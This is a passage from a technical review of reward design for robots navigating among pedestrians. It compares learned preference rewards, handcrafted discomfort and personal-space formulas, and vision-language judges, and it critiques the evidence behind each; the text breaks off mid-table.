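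Other comments were about the robots' routes. One participant liked that FAPL's robot turned aside to leave enough space before it came near. Another liked that it went around the crowd from the start, whereas SARL's robot drove into the middle. Planning ahead like this is hard to specify in a formula based only on the current gap between the robot and people, although a robot can still learn it indirectly from a handcrafted reward if early detours prevent later penalties.

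The same laboratory soon ran a trial that comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. For *NaviSTAR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 comparisons from more than ten raters and designed a new network to represent the crowd. They combined two networks with two training methods and had eight participants rate a physical robot under each combination. The scores below are summed ratings of comfort and naturalness, on a scale from 20 to 100.

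| Network | Handcrafted reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 80 | 89 |
| New network | 86 | 93 |

Policies trained with the learned reward scored 9 points higher with the older network and 7 points higher with the new one. The new network scored 6 points higher than the older one without the learned reward and 4 points higher with it. A gain of 7 to 9 points is a rise of about 0.4 on each of the two five-point questions. It is encouraging that the learned reward went with higher scores for both networks, and that the scores came from people who met the robot. However, the policies with the learned reward were also trained with soft actor-critic, while the others used a different algorithm, so the effect of the reward cannot be separated from that of the algorithm. The sample was also very small, with eight people, seven of them men.

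Some later work uses this kind of learning without human raters. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses written rules to choose the better clip in each pair.

### HALO's questions about camera views

FAPL needs a simulator because its robot has to try out each new version of the policy. HALO trains entirely on recordings instead, so its reward can use real camera images. Seneviratne and colleagues took 25 scenes, with about 107,000 images, from a collection of recordings of people steering wheeled and legged robots around a university campus in Texas. Nearly all of that driving was successful, so they recorded another 116 scenes, about 100 of which end just before the robot would have hit something or done something else unsafe.

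For each image, an annotator answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down, or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally. If nothing important had changed since the last image, the annotator could keep the earlier answers, which made it possible to label so many images.

A formula turns the annotator's answers into a ranking of 25 commands, which combine five speeds with five rates of turning. A reference command always ranks first. This is normally what the human operator did at that moment, but if the annotator reported danger, it is a correction, usually a slower speed and a sharp turn. When the answers favour one direction, the formula puts at least 95% of its weight on that direction.

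The reward model itself takes the camera image and one command. It works out the strip of ground that the robot would cover if it followed the command, marks that strip on the image, and gives more weight to what the image shows there. Its output is a single number for how good the command is. It does not know where the robot is going, so the designers had to add the goal:

reward = −(distance to goal)/5 − (heading error) + (HALO score)/5

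For comparison, the team wrote a handcrafted reward with the same two goal terms, a penalty for obstacles that a laser scanner detects, and a penalty for sudden changes of command. The formula printed for HALO has no penalty for sudden changes, so the two rewards may differ in that respect too.

In offline training, a policy may favour an action that never occurs in the recordings because its estimated return is too high, and no trial corrects the estimate. The team's main algorithm, implicit Q-learning, does not estimate returns for such actions. It estimates the return of the better recorded actions in each situation, then trains the policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than expected. A second algorithm, TD3-BC, trains the policy to achieve a high estimated return, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

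The team also used the reward without training a policy, in a conventional planner called the dynamic window approach. Five times a second, this planner considers a range of possible commands, simulates each for one second and takes the one with the lowest cost. The team replaced the usual obstacle cost with the HALO score, so that the planner steers by camera. A learned reward like this can serve several systems, and an engineer can change its weight without retraining anything.

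### Results on the outdoor robot

The tests used a Clearpath Husky, a heavy wheeled robot that is not in the training data. It drove ten times with each system across a pedestrian crossing outdoors, past people in low light, and along an indoor corridor with glass walls. The table shows how many runs reached the goal without a collision.

| System | Crossing | Low light | Glass corridor | Total of 30 |
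|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning, HALO reward | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 |
| Implicit Q-learning, handcrafted reward | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| TD3-BC, HALO reward | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| TD3-BC, handcrafted reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner with HALO reward | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| Planner with laser scanner | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

With implicit Q-learning, the HALO reward led to 25 successes and the handcrafted one to 6. Even with so few runs, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that judgements about images can produce a better reward than one particular formula based on laser measurements.

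The failures suggest that the designer's measurements missed hazards, such as glass and kerbs, that a person looking at the image recognises at once. A laser beam passes through glass, so a reward based on it does not penalise a policy for heading towards a glass wall, and the planner that relied on the scanner failed in all ten corridor runs. Policies with the handcrafted reward also got stuck heading for a kerb and drove into bushes. HALO thus supports the argument that people's judgements can cover what such measurements miss, at least for physical hazards.

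The abstract gives an improvement of at least 33.3% in success rate, 12.9% in path length and 26.6% in closeness to a human operator's path. These figures all compare HALO with VANP, another camera-based system, at the crossing. The trained policy achieved the first two and the planner the third, so neither achieved all three there. In low light, the trained policy beat VANP by more than this on all three measures. But the figures leave out systems with a laser scanner. The ordinary planner with a laser scanner equalled HALO's best success rate at the crossing and beat it in low light. In the conference proceedings, Seneviratne and colleagues report only improved performance, without percentages.

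The team reports that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then steered into it once the obstacle was out of view, and that it took little account of its own width. Different versions saved during the same training also behaved differently. One might drive well outdoors while another might be better at avoiding people indoors, and nobody could tell which was which before testing them.

### Comfort or clearance?

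HALO's name includes the words "human preference", but four of its five questions are about what the robot can do. An annotator will answer that the robot cannot turn left whether a wall or a person is there, so the answers show that something is in the way but not whether a person would mind the robot's approach.

A ranking compares only commands for the same image, so it cannot show whether an empty hall is a better place to be than the middle of a crowd. An additional term in training pulls the model's output towards a numerical score. That score rises with the number of yes answers to the first four questions, so it is highest where the robot has the most freedom to move.

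HALO can still learn manners in two ways. First, the fifth question is about suboptimal behaviour, so an annotator could use it to mark a robot that cuts between two friends. Second, the reference command comes from human operators whose recorded driving is meant to be socially compliant. If an operator slowed down for a pedestrian, the slower command ranks first. In that case, though, HALO learns manners from demonstrations, and the annotators mostly add information about where else the robot could have gone.

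In low light, the planner with the HALO reward kept a wide distance from pedestrians, but the policy trained on the same reward often passed closer to them on its way to the goal. The team measured success, path length and similarity to an operator's path, but did not ask the pedestrians anything.

A direct test would show the reward model pairs of images that differ only in whether a person or a rubbish bin stands beside the path. If the model gives a close pass the same score in both, it is measuring only clearance. The test could also compare a person facing the robot with one facing away, since the passing experiments by Neggers and colleagues found that people are less comfortable when a robot comes from behind.

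Another remedy is to ask raters for their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons in which raters also ticked reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. Their model predicts both the choice and the reasons. Adding its output to a handcrafted reward raised a simulated off-road robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The simulator had no pedestrians, so the experiment did not test comfort, but the same tick-boxes would show whether people reject a path because it crowds somebody or because it leads into a wall.

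### Copying the preferred path or optimising a reward

A robot could copy the path that people judged best, without a reward model. *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from HALO's laboratory, tested this approach. The team drew four possible paths on each of 187,920 camera images: the recorded one, two rotated versions of it, and one that followed an annotator's hint about which side to favour. Eight annotators compared the paths in pairs and chose the safer or more appropriate one, taking into account the people nearby as well as obstacles and progress. The six pairs per image gave more than 1.1 million comparisons. Two annotators judged each scene and agreed 79% of the time.

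The team used these comparisons to adjust three existing camera-based navigation networks with two methods. One method trained the networks to copy the path that had won the most comparisons. The other trained a reward model, whose predictions matched people's choices in 83% of new pairs, and then adjusted the networks to produce paths with a higher predicted reward. A penalty kept these paths from straying too far from the original networks' paths. Because the reward model scores a drawn path, the training program can calculate how moving each point would change the score, so the robot doesn't need to try out the paths.

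Compared with networks trained on the recorded paths, copying reduced the number of planned paths that came within a robot's width of an obstacle by 49.7% on average on recorded images, and optimising the reward reduced it by 53.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the judgements, and the reward model added a little.

The team then ran 135 trials with a four-legged robot as pedestrians walked towards it. The ordinary networks reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs, those that copied preferred paths in 22, and those that optimised the reward in 25. The difference of three successes between copying and the reward is well within chance. Collisions and interventions differed more, averaging 0.96 per run with the ordinary networks, 0.53 with copying and 0.21 with the reward, so the reward model may be worth having for safety. But when an experiment compares a learned reward only with a handcrafted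 one, copying could have achieved much of the improvement that seems to come from the learned reward. The FAPL and HALO experiments have this problem too, because both gave their policies human driving to learn from.

*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward model. Its preferences come from people who supervise delivery robots on real pavements. When an operator takes over because the robot is doing something unsafe or socially inappropriate, the operator's command counts as preferred to the robot's. Training then makes the robot more likely to choose such commands and less likely to choose the rejected ones. On 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 km, the share of distance under an operator's control fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, and the number of interventions per kilometre fell by about half.

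Operators watch the street through the robot's camera and are responsible for its safety, so their interventions are better evidence of risk than of whether a passer-by felt crowded. But they judge real encounters, in which people react to the robot, and collecting their judgements takes little extra work because they are already watching.

The same study shows that such training can make a policy worse. In simulation, where a planning program supplied the corrections in place of an operator, the original policy succeeded in 42% of runs and the adjusted one in 55%. Without the part of the training that keeps the new policy close to the original, success fell to 29%.

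## Rewards made without human judges: rules, simulated teachers and measured discomfort

Human comparisons take time to collect, and the training experiments above relied on small groups of raters. Some teams still learn a reward from comparisons but have a program make them. Others have gone back to writing the reward by hand, based on research into how people behave around each other. Any success they have without human judges helps show how much the judges contribute.

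### Written rules that choose the better clip

For *SPLC*, Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid both designing a detailed reward and paying people to compare clips. They also regarded the subjectivity of human raters as a source of error. Their program draws pairs of 15-step clips from recorded simulator runs and labels each pair with three criteria:

1. If the robot hits a pedestrian in only one clip, the other clip wins, with a label of 0.9 to 0.1.
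2. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets closer to its goal wins, with a label of 0.7 to 0.3.
3. The time the robot spends in pedestrians' danger zones shifts the second label by a small amount, α.

The shift is

α = 0.1 × tanh((μ₀ − μ₁) / (μmax − μmin))

where μ₀ and μ₁ measure how often the robot was in a danger zone in each clip, and the denominator is the range of that measure in the data. The fraction never exceeds 1, so α never exceeds 0.076. If the robot gets one centimetre further in one clip while crowding a pedestrian throughout, that clip still beats one in which the robot keeps clear, by at least 0.62 to 0.38.

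The program then fits a reward model to 2,000 labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. A label of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.2 between the two clips' reward totals. Suppose a robot crowds people throughout some clips and never in others, but makes the same average progress in both. The crowded clips then get an average label of 0.42, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.31. Fifteen steps of crowding therefore reduce the reward about a seventh as much as a collision does. The constants 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 determine that ratio, so the designers still set the weights, but in the labels instead of the reward.

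Chen and colleagues trained policies offline from a recorded dataset in which the robot reached its goal in 76.2% of runs and collided in 23.6%. They used three training algorithms and compared their reward with a handcrafted one and one learned from human comparisons. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 500 simulated runs with six pedestrians.

| Algorithm | Handcrafted reward | Human comparisons | Rule-made comparisons |
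|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3-BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

The differences in the first row are no larger than chance could produce, but those in the other two rows are large. However, the same handcrafted reward led to 93.4% success with one algorithm and 36.4% with another, so it must contain enough information to train a good policy. Its numerical form probably works poorly with some algorithms.

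The comparison with human labels also favours the rules, because they reward progress and the avoidance of collisions, which are what the tests measure. Human raters may have preferred some clips for reasons the tests did not count, such as the robot keeping farther from people. The team did not measure that distance or ask anyone about comfort. It also ran the policy on a small real robot, which got past five pedestrians without a collision, but nobody rated that run either.

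### What the reward model adds to its rules

The program computes every label from positions, so the reward model cannot learn anything about people's opinions that the rules leave out. The model can still be more useful for training than the rules. Since each label applies to all 15 steps of a clip, steps that often lead to collisions get low rewards before anyone is hit, whereas a handcrafted collision penalty comes only at the moment of impact. The model can also use earlier steps in the clip and weight some steps more than others.

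This is an engineering benefit and may explain the better results with two of the algorithms. It only weakly supports the team's larger claim that the method quantifies broad social norms, such as following the lanes that form in a crowd. The model could reward lane-following only to the extent that it helps the robot make progress or avoid people.

A simple test would be to turn the three criteria directly into a reward, with a collision penalty, a progress term and a small penalty for time in danger zones, and to adjust the reward's scale for each algorithm. If policies trained on that reward did as well as those trained with the reward model, the comparisons and the model would be unnecessary.

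### A rare near-collision

Simulated teachers are better suited to testing a learning method than to replacing people, because researchers know exactly what the teacher prefers and can check whether the method recovers it. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them to test an assumption about risk. The same robot action can turn out well or badly depending on what pedestrians do, and most reward learning assumes that people judge such an action by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

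Suppose that a hospital robot can squeeze past a visitor. There is a 98% chance that this saves time, worth +1, and a 2% chance of a near-collision, worth −20. Waiting is worth 0.4 for certain. The expected utility of squeezing past is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58

so someone who judges by expected utility would prefer the robot to squeeze past.

Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose, changes both the values and the probabilities. A loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, and an unlikely event counts for more than its probability:

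v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, this person treats the 98% chance as 91% and the 2% chance as 7.7%. Squeezing past is now worth 0.91 − 2.42 = −1.51 and waiting is worth 0.45, so this person would strongly prefer the robot to wait.

A learning program that assumes expected utility can reproduce such a strong preference, a gap of 1.96 between the two actions, only by valuing a near-collision at about −127 instead of −20. The policy would then use this exaggerated value everywhere, including in dense crowds where near-collisions are common and people do not overweight them. By the same formula, people treat a 50% chance of a loss as if it were only 46%.

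In the experiment, a simulated robot chose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The team simulated each action 50 times per scene and recorded five features of each outcome: the closest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians deviated because of the robot, progress, smoothness and collisions. Three simulated teachers then compared the actions. One used expected utility, one used prospect theory with the standard parameters, and one was even more sensitive to risk. The team measured regret, which is how much worse the learner's chosen action is than the teacher's.

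Regret was lower when the learner's assumption matched the teacher. With the risk-sensitive teachers, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. The expected-utility learner did better with the expected-utility teacher. Prospect theory includes expected utility as a special case, so the prospect-theory learner could have matched that performance, but it had more parameters to estimate from the same data. The results appear only as curves, averaged over five repetitions.

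The result is partly built into the experiment, because the better learner used the same formula that had generated the answers. The experiment shows how much a wrong assumption harms learning if people choose as prospect theory describes, but no people took part, and Tung and colleagues leave a test with people for later. Human raters would also need to see the risk, because a clip of a robot squeezing past safely does not show the 2% chance of it going wrong.

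Even when a learner separates people's values from their attitude to risk, the designer must decide how the robot should treat people's tendency to overweight rare events. If this tendency is a mistake, the robot should use the true probabilities and squeeze past, but if it is part of what makes people uneasy around robots, the robot should wait.

### A discomfort formula from psychological experiments

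The best evidence from people for an explicit reward comes from Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, who took a formula from earlier psychological experiments on how people walk around each other. The discomfort between the robot and one person is

F = I(robot) × I(person) / d²

where d is the distance between them in metres. Each I is the influence of one party on the other:

I = m × f(θ) + n + 1.43 × (body size)

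Here f(θ) is 1 when that party faces the other, falls to 0 at a right angle and stays there beyond it. Body size is measured in the direction of the other party. The constants m and n were fitted to the earlier experiments and are 0.438 and 0.630 for the person and 0.321 and 0.856 for the robot.

F is about 2.3 when the robot and the person face each other 1 m apart, and about 1.6 if the person's back is turned. Doubling the distance cuts F to a quarter. The program divides F by 10.18 and caps the result at 1, which it reaches at about half a metre when the two are face to face.

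The robot moves in steps of 45 cm. For each step, it gets a reward of up to 1 for progress, loses 1 for the energy used and loses half the total discomfort. The printed equation adds the discomfort, presumably by mistake, since the robot kept farther away when the team increased the weight on discomfort. Leaving discounting aside, one extra step lowers the reward by 1, as much as two steps at maximum discomfort beside one person. A one-step detour is therefore worthwhile only if it avoids more discomfort than those two steps would cause.

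In 42 test scenes with one person standing in the way, the robot passed in front of the person 5 times with the full formula and 23 times without the facing term.

Thirty students and staff then stood in virtual reality in the place of one of the people in the scene, and rated an agent's behaviour from 1 to 5 as it walked past. Paths from the trained policy scored 4.21 on average, 1.12 points more than those from the better of two older rule-based planners. Three times as many people took part as in the FAPL trial.

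But neither of the older planners was trained by reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that the discomfort formula is better than the standard 0.2 m penalty or than a reward learned from ratings. The scale also mixed comfort with efficiency, since its top score described a path that was both considerate and highly rational. Participants saw the agent's start and goal before each trial, so they could mark down a needless detour. The agent had audible footsteps, and people may react differently to a robot on wheels.

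The formula treats a robot passing behind someone as less disturbing than one passing in front, but people stood still in all the scenes. In the passing experiments by Neggers and colleagues, people who were walking felt least comfortable when a robot overtook them. Both findings may be correct, since standing and walking are different situations, but a designer would need new measurements before using the formula in a moving crowd.

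### Personal-space zones as a reward

Soualhi and colleagues base their reward on Hall's zones. The cost at distance d from a person is the sum of four bell curves:

φ(d) = Σ A × exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

| Zone | Centre μ | Spread σ | Weight A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.05 |

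This gives a cost of 0.41 at 0.5 m, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.06 at 2 m. The program adds up the costs around everyone the robot detects, compresses the total to between 0 and 1, and averages it over a disc of radius 5 m around the robot. If the average changes by ΔC during a step, the robot gets a reward of −15 × ΔC. It also gets fixed rewards for arriving and colliding, and a reward for progress.

The team trained two existing navigation networks with this reward and with three alternatives that differed only in the social term. The table shows one network's results when 15 simulated people cross a circle.

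| Social term | Reached goal | Average closest distance | Time within 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.48 m | 11.1% |
| Distance penalty | 81% | 0.53 m | 8.8% |
| Penalty for closing speed | 86% | 0.55 m | 7.3% |
| Personal-space zones | 87% | 0.65 m | 6.6% |

The zone reward also produced the largest minimum distance with the other network and in a corridor. Trips took only slightly longer, averaging 12.0 seconds compared with 11.5 without a social term. This is a much fairer comparison of rewards than most in this field, because the team kept the training algorithm the same and repeated each training run three times.

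Why the reward works is less clear. The robot loses reward as it approaches someone and regains it as it moves away. This is close to the potential shaping that Skalse and colleagues analysed, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The only lasting penalty comes from discounting and from where the run starts and ends. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Soualhi and colleagues used, reward regained ten steps later is worth about 10% less than the reward lost. The reward may therefore help mainly by guiding the search for a good policy, and Soualhi and colleagues credit its frequent, smooth feedback.

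The averaging also gives the outer zones more influence than the inner ones, because they cover much more ground and the published settings give ground several metres from the robot nearly as much weight as ground beside it. The intimate zone supplies less than 5% of one person's contribution to the average, and the public zone supplies the largest share. The reward therefore discourages the robot from entering crowded areas more than from brushing past somebody, which fits the wide, outlying routes in the team's examples.

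The same averaging may explain why stretching the field along each person's direction of movement worked worse than keeping it round. With the same network, the stretched field raised the time within 0.45 m from 6.6% to 11.7%, and it did not make the robot favour passing behind people. The team attributes this to a less smooth training signal, but averaging over several metres would also blur the difference between front and back. The RLSLM formula preserves that difference because it measures discomfort at the robot's own position.

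No people rated these policies, and the team leaves a preference study for later. Increasing the weight on personal space made the robot keep more distance from people, but too high a weight made it reach its goal less often.

### What a larger penalty costs

In *EmoBipedNav*, Zhu, Raju and colleagues (2025) faced the same trade-off with Digit, a two-legged robot that walked at no more than 0.4 m/s. Their reward subtracts 0.1 for each step on which the robot is within 0.2 m of a person who looks happy, 0.35 m of one who looks neutral, or 0.5 m of one who looks angry, sad, fearful or surprised. With a penalty of 0.6, the robot intruded less often but became more cautious and took longer to arrive, though the team gives no figures for this test. They chose the final values by trial and error and call the combination feasible but suboptimal.

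The penalty matters so much because the robot earns only 0.3 for each metre of progress, or about 0.05 for a step at full speed. A penalty of 0.1 cancels the reward for two such steps, while a penalty of 0.6 cancels the reward for more than twelve and equals the penalty for a collision. Psychological research can help determine how far away a robot should stay, but these experiments do not show how much delay is worth accepting to keep that distance.

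Zhu and colleagues cite the finding that people keep farther away from someone who looks angry or sad. That finding is about the comfort of the person keeping away, so it doesn't show how much room the angry or sad person wants.

### How far the robot disturbs people's paths

A robot can keep its distance and still make someone stop or turn aside. *SACSoN* (2023) describes a penalty for this. A network predicts where a pedestrian will walk if the robot follows its plan and where they would walk if the robot stood still. The penalty grows with the difference between the two paths. The method requires recordings of people moving near robots but no ratings. A separate term keeps the robot at a safe distance.

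Because the baseline is a stationary robot, a robot that has stopped in a doorway gets no penalty from this term, however many people have to squeeze around it. *SACSoN* mentions the alternative of comparing against no robot at all, which would remove the problem.

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead rewards the robot for preserving people's empowerment, meaning their ability to influence where they will be next. The tests also measured how long the simulated people took to reach their own goals. People took the longest around the robot trained with SARL, which would not have shown up in measures of the robot's own performance because its trip was short.

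Simulated people can also supply the reward. *SINRL* (Tretter, Flögel and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme from *Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024) in which each person has a preferred speed and a personal radius between 0.3 and 0.7 m. The robot loses reward for entering someone's radius or for moving at a very different speed. It cannot observe the radius and has to infer it from how the person moves.

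In one scenario, the best policy of this kind had 27 intrusions in 200 runs, compared with 203 for SARL. But its reward penalised those intrusions, and SARL's did not. The simulated people also differ from each other only in ways the designers chose.

A robot could use its cameras to check measures of disturbance against real pedestrians without interrupting anyone. But a change of course is an imperfect sign of discomfort. Some people step aside without minding, and a person startled by a robot overtaking them may keep walking straight ahead.

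### Vision-language models as judges

Designers have written rules for many situations. *RANGER* (2026) describes separate rewards for several social skills, such as keeping 0.65 m clear of a group in conversation. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) includes a penalty of 0.25 for passing people on the wrong side where there is a keep-left or keep-right convention. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* has two collision penalties, and the heavier one applies only if the robot was at fault for failing to yield to a pedestrian who was visible ahead.

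None of these rules would make a robot keep clear of someone on a ladder or stay out of a photograph. A vision-language model might recognise such situations from an image. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) surveys systems that use these models as evaluators. In one such system, VLM-Social-Nav, the model recommends a movement based on the camera image, and the robot's planner penalises departures from that recommendation.

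*From Obstacles to Etiquette* describes a robot whose model judges whole paths instead. The planner draws three to six collision-free paths on the camera image, and the model picks the one that best follows common social conventions. The team tested a four-legged robot in four scenes: a window cleaner on a ladder, two people walking and talking, a photographer taking someone's picture, and a queue at a vending machine. In three trials of each scene, the robot never entered the areas the team had marked off limits. VLM-Social-Nav did nearly as well at the ladder, but in the scene with two people walking, it blocked a pedestrian by stopping and turning in front of them, and it got stuck near the queue.

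These results suggest that such models can account for much more context than a distance formula can. However, the team decided in advance what the robot should do in each scene and did not survey the people in it, so the trials measure agreement with the team's expectations. The team also reports that the model receives only the current image, so it can miss the end of a long queue, and that several activities at once can confuse it.

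GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, was too slow to use on the robot, so the team had it choose paths in 4,851 recorded images and trained the judge, a smaller model, to make the same choices. Speed is a common obstacle. Cai and colleagues give response times from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds, while a robot among people has to update its movement about ten times a second. *Think When It Matters* (2026) describes a compromise in which a policy trained with an explicit social penalty drives most of the time and a vision-language model takes over near people.

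A vision-language model's speed matters much less if it evaluates recordings during training. Seneviratne and colleagues mention earlier work that used such models to label comparisons for a reward model. Using this method in SPLC would replace its rules with a model that can respond to anything visible. But a policy trained this way would optimise predictions of the vision-language model's labels, which are only predictions of what people think.

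Those opinions are worth checking first. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *E-SocialNav* that a small model trained on a modest set of human annotations matched people's descriptions and choices of action better than general-purpose models without such training. Cai and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which vision-language models had difficulty interpreting spatial and social scenes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

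The judge's instructions also matter. The model in *SleepWalk* (2026) scores a robot's path from 0 to 5 on starting point, goal completion, obstacle avoidance and efficiency. These criteria don't include people's comfort, so a robot could get full marks even if it drove between two people in conversation.

### Data, inspection and context

The approaches make different demands on designers and cover different situations.

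| Source of the reward | Data from people | What a designer can inspect | Context covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons made by rules | None | The rules, but not the reward model | Collisions, progress and danger zones |
| Risk-aware learning | Comparisons of uncertain outcomes, so far only simulated | A weight for each feature and the risk parameters | The listed features |
| RLSLM's discomfort formula | Earlier psychological experiments | Everything | Distance and facing direction |
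| Personal-space zones | Published distances | Everything | Distance and crowding |
| Disturbance of paths | Recordings or a simulation of pedestrians | The penalty, but not the network that predicts paths | Whatever changes people's paths |
| Vision-language judge | None for each new scene | The instructions and the reasons the model gives | Potentially anything visible |

A reward written as a formula is easy to inspect. The published equations show that the personal-space reward gives back most of its penalties, and that SPLC penalizes a collision seven times as heavily as 15 steps of crowding. Finding the same facts about a neural network trained on ratings would take many experiments. The RLSLM trial also shows that a policy can receive high comfort ratings even though nobody rated robot movements to train it.

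None of these studies had people compare a robot trained on an explicit formula with one trained on a learned reward, so for now the choice depends on the situation. A formula may be enough in an open hall where distance and direction matter most, but it will leave out much of what bothers people in a hospital ward full of ladders, queues and worried relatives.

Designers could also write the reward formula themselves and use people's comparisons only to set its weights. Tung and colleagues already learn just five weights and a few risk parameters. For a robot like Digit, designers could show people a slow walk that gives everyone room and a faster one that comes closer, then set the discomfort penalty to match their choices.

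## How people are asked, and whose judgement counts

Whether people prefer a robot to pass them closely or leave more room may depend on how they view the two paths. To test this, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had people judge the same pairs of robot paths three times: in a virtual reality headset, in a video from above, and in a video from the viewpoint of the person the robot was passing.

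### The same paths in a headset and on a screen

In each scene, a small simulated robot drove around boxes and one stationary person. Both paths in a pair had the same start and goal, and neither included a collision. Thirty-one participants, with an average age of 25, each judged 25 pairs in all three views, which gave 2,325 choices. They could not replay a path or call a pair a tie.

People made the same choice in two different views only 67% to 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The team concludes that preferences change with the interface. But nobody judged a pair twice in the same view, so ordinary inconsistency may explain much of the disagreement. If a person picks the path they favour 81% of the time in every view, their answers about a pair in two views will match 69% of the time. The two kinds of video agreed with each other slightly less than either agreed with the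 headset, so the headset was not the outlier.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. When people changed their minds, the path they chose on a screen tended to be shorter and straighter than the one they chose in the headset, and it sometimes brought the robot closer to the person. Random slips should roughly cancel out. The team did not test the pattern for statistical significance, but a small gap could plausibly look more acceptable from above than from beside the robot. If so, models such as SNGNN and SN26, which learned from overhead views, may let robots come too close.

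The team then trained a reward model on the choices from each view and added its output, with a weight of 0.2, to a handcrafted reward that had no term for keeping away from the person. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Source of the preferences | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 9.6 s | 5.8% |
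| Video from above | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 9.7 s | 5.8% |
| Video from the person's position | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 11.0 s | 4.9% |
| No preferences | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 9.8 s | 5.2% |

The policy trained on choices people made in a headset gave the person 13 cm more room than the one trained on choices from overhead videos, and took no longer. The overhead-video policy even passed closer to the person than one trained without any preferences. These differences fit the pattern in people's choices, but chance could also explain them because de Heuvel and colleagues report only one policy per view. They also did not have anyone rate the finished policies.

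Participants felt more confident when wearing the headset, and about four-fifths ranked its view as the most useful. Their confidence does not show that their answers were closer to what they would want from a real robot, which could be tested by putting the same people beside one.

Some qualities are hard to judge on a screen. In Choi, Dance and colleagues' *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (2020), from Naver Labs, raters had trouble seeing how fast a simulated robot was moving and how close it came to obstacles. So the team displayed numbers beside the clips, including the robot's speed and its shortest estimated time to a collision. These help people notice differences, but may also lead them to focus on whatever the designers chose to measure.

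### Asking for reasons

A rater may prefer a clip even though the robot came too close to a group in it, and the choice alone does not show that problem. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) addressed this in *PREDILECT* by asking people to explain their choices in writing.

Their program gave each explanation to the language model GPT-4, along with a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. GPT-4 picked out the features that the rater had mentioned, whether the rater approved, and whether the value was high or low. For a complaint about closeness, the answer would be "distance to people, negative, low". A search program then found the part of the preferred clip where the robot was closest to people and marked it as a bad moment. Extra terms in the reward model's training raised the reward for good moments and lowered it for bad ones. (The printed formula has these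 signs the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.)

Forty online raters tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot that drove among three people. Half gave only choices, and the other half could add reasons. Each rater judged 20 pairs, for 400 judgements per group. The team asked raters to imagine being the people in the scene, but also to consider how well the robot reached its goal. The reward levelled off just above 0.8 in training with reasons, compared with about 0.6 without them. As in the headset study, nobody judged the finished policies.

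GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on which feature a rater meant 86% of the time, and on whether the rater approved or disapproved 77% of the time. Raters had not mentioned about 12% of the features it reported. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a check of as few as 35 descriptions. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the list of three features would limit them too. If a rater wrote that the robot had cut between two friends, the program could record this only as a complaint about distance.

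Holk and colleagues also trained a version that used only reasons related to safety. It kept a stronger repulsion from people throughout training, while the repulsion faded in the version trained on choices alone. This helps a designer who wants a cautious robot, but it also means the designer decides which of the raters' reasons count.

### Judging the reward or the decision

The Bradley-Terry formula, in its usual form, assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. The main alternative is that they compare regret, meaning how much worse the robot's decisions were than the best ones available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that the robot can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the highest it can expect if it first takes action a. Then

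regret = sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps of the clip

A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of zero. The probability of each choice follows the same logistic formula as before, with lower regret replacing higher reward.

Suppose a hospital robot is six steps from a lift, and the only way there is through a doorway where someone is standing. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward, the step beside the person subtracts another 2, and reaching the lift adds 20. Its highest possible total from the start is therefore 20 − 6 − 2 = 12. In clip 1, the robot drives three steps back along an empty corridor. In clip 2, it drives three steps forward and passes the person.

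| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best total available afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
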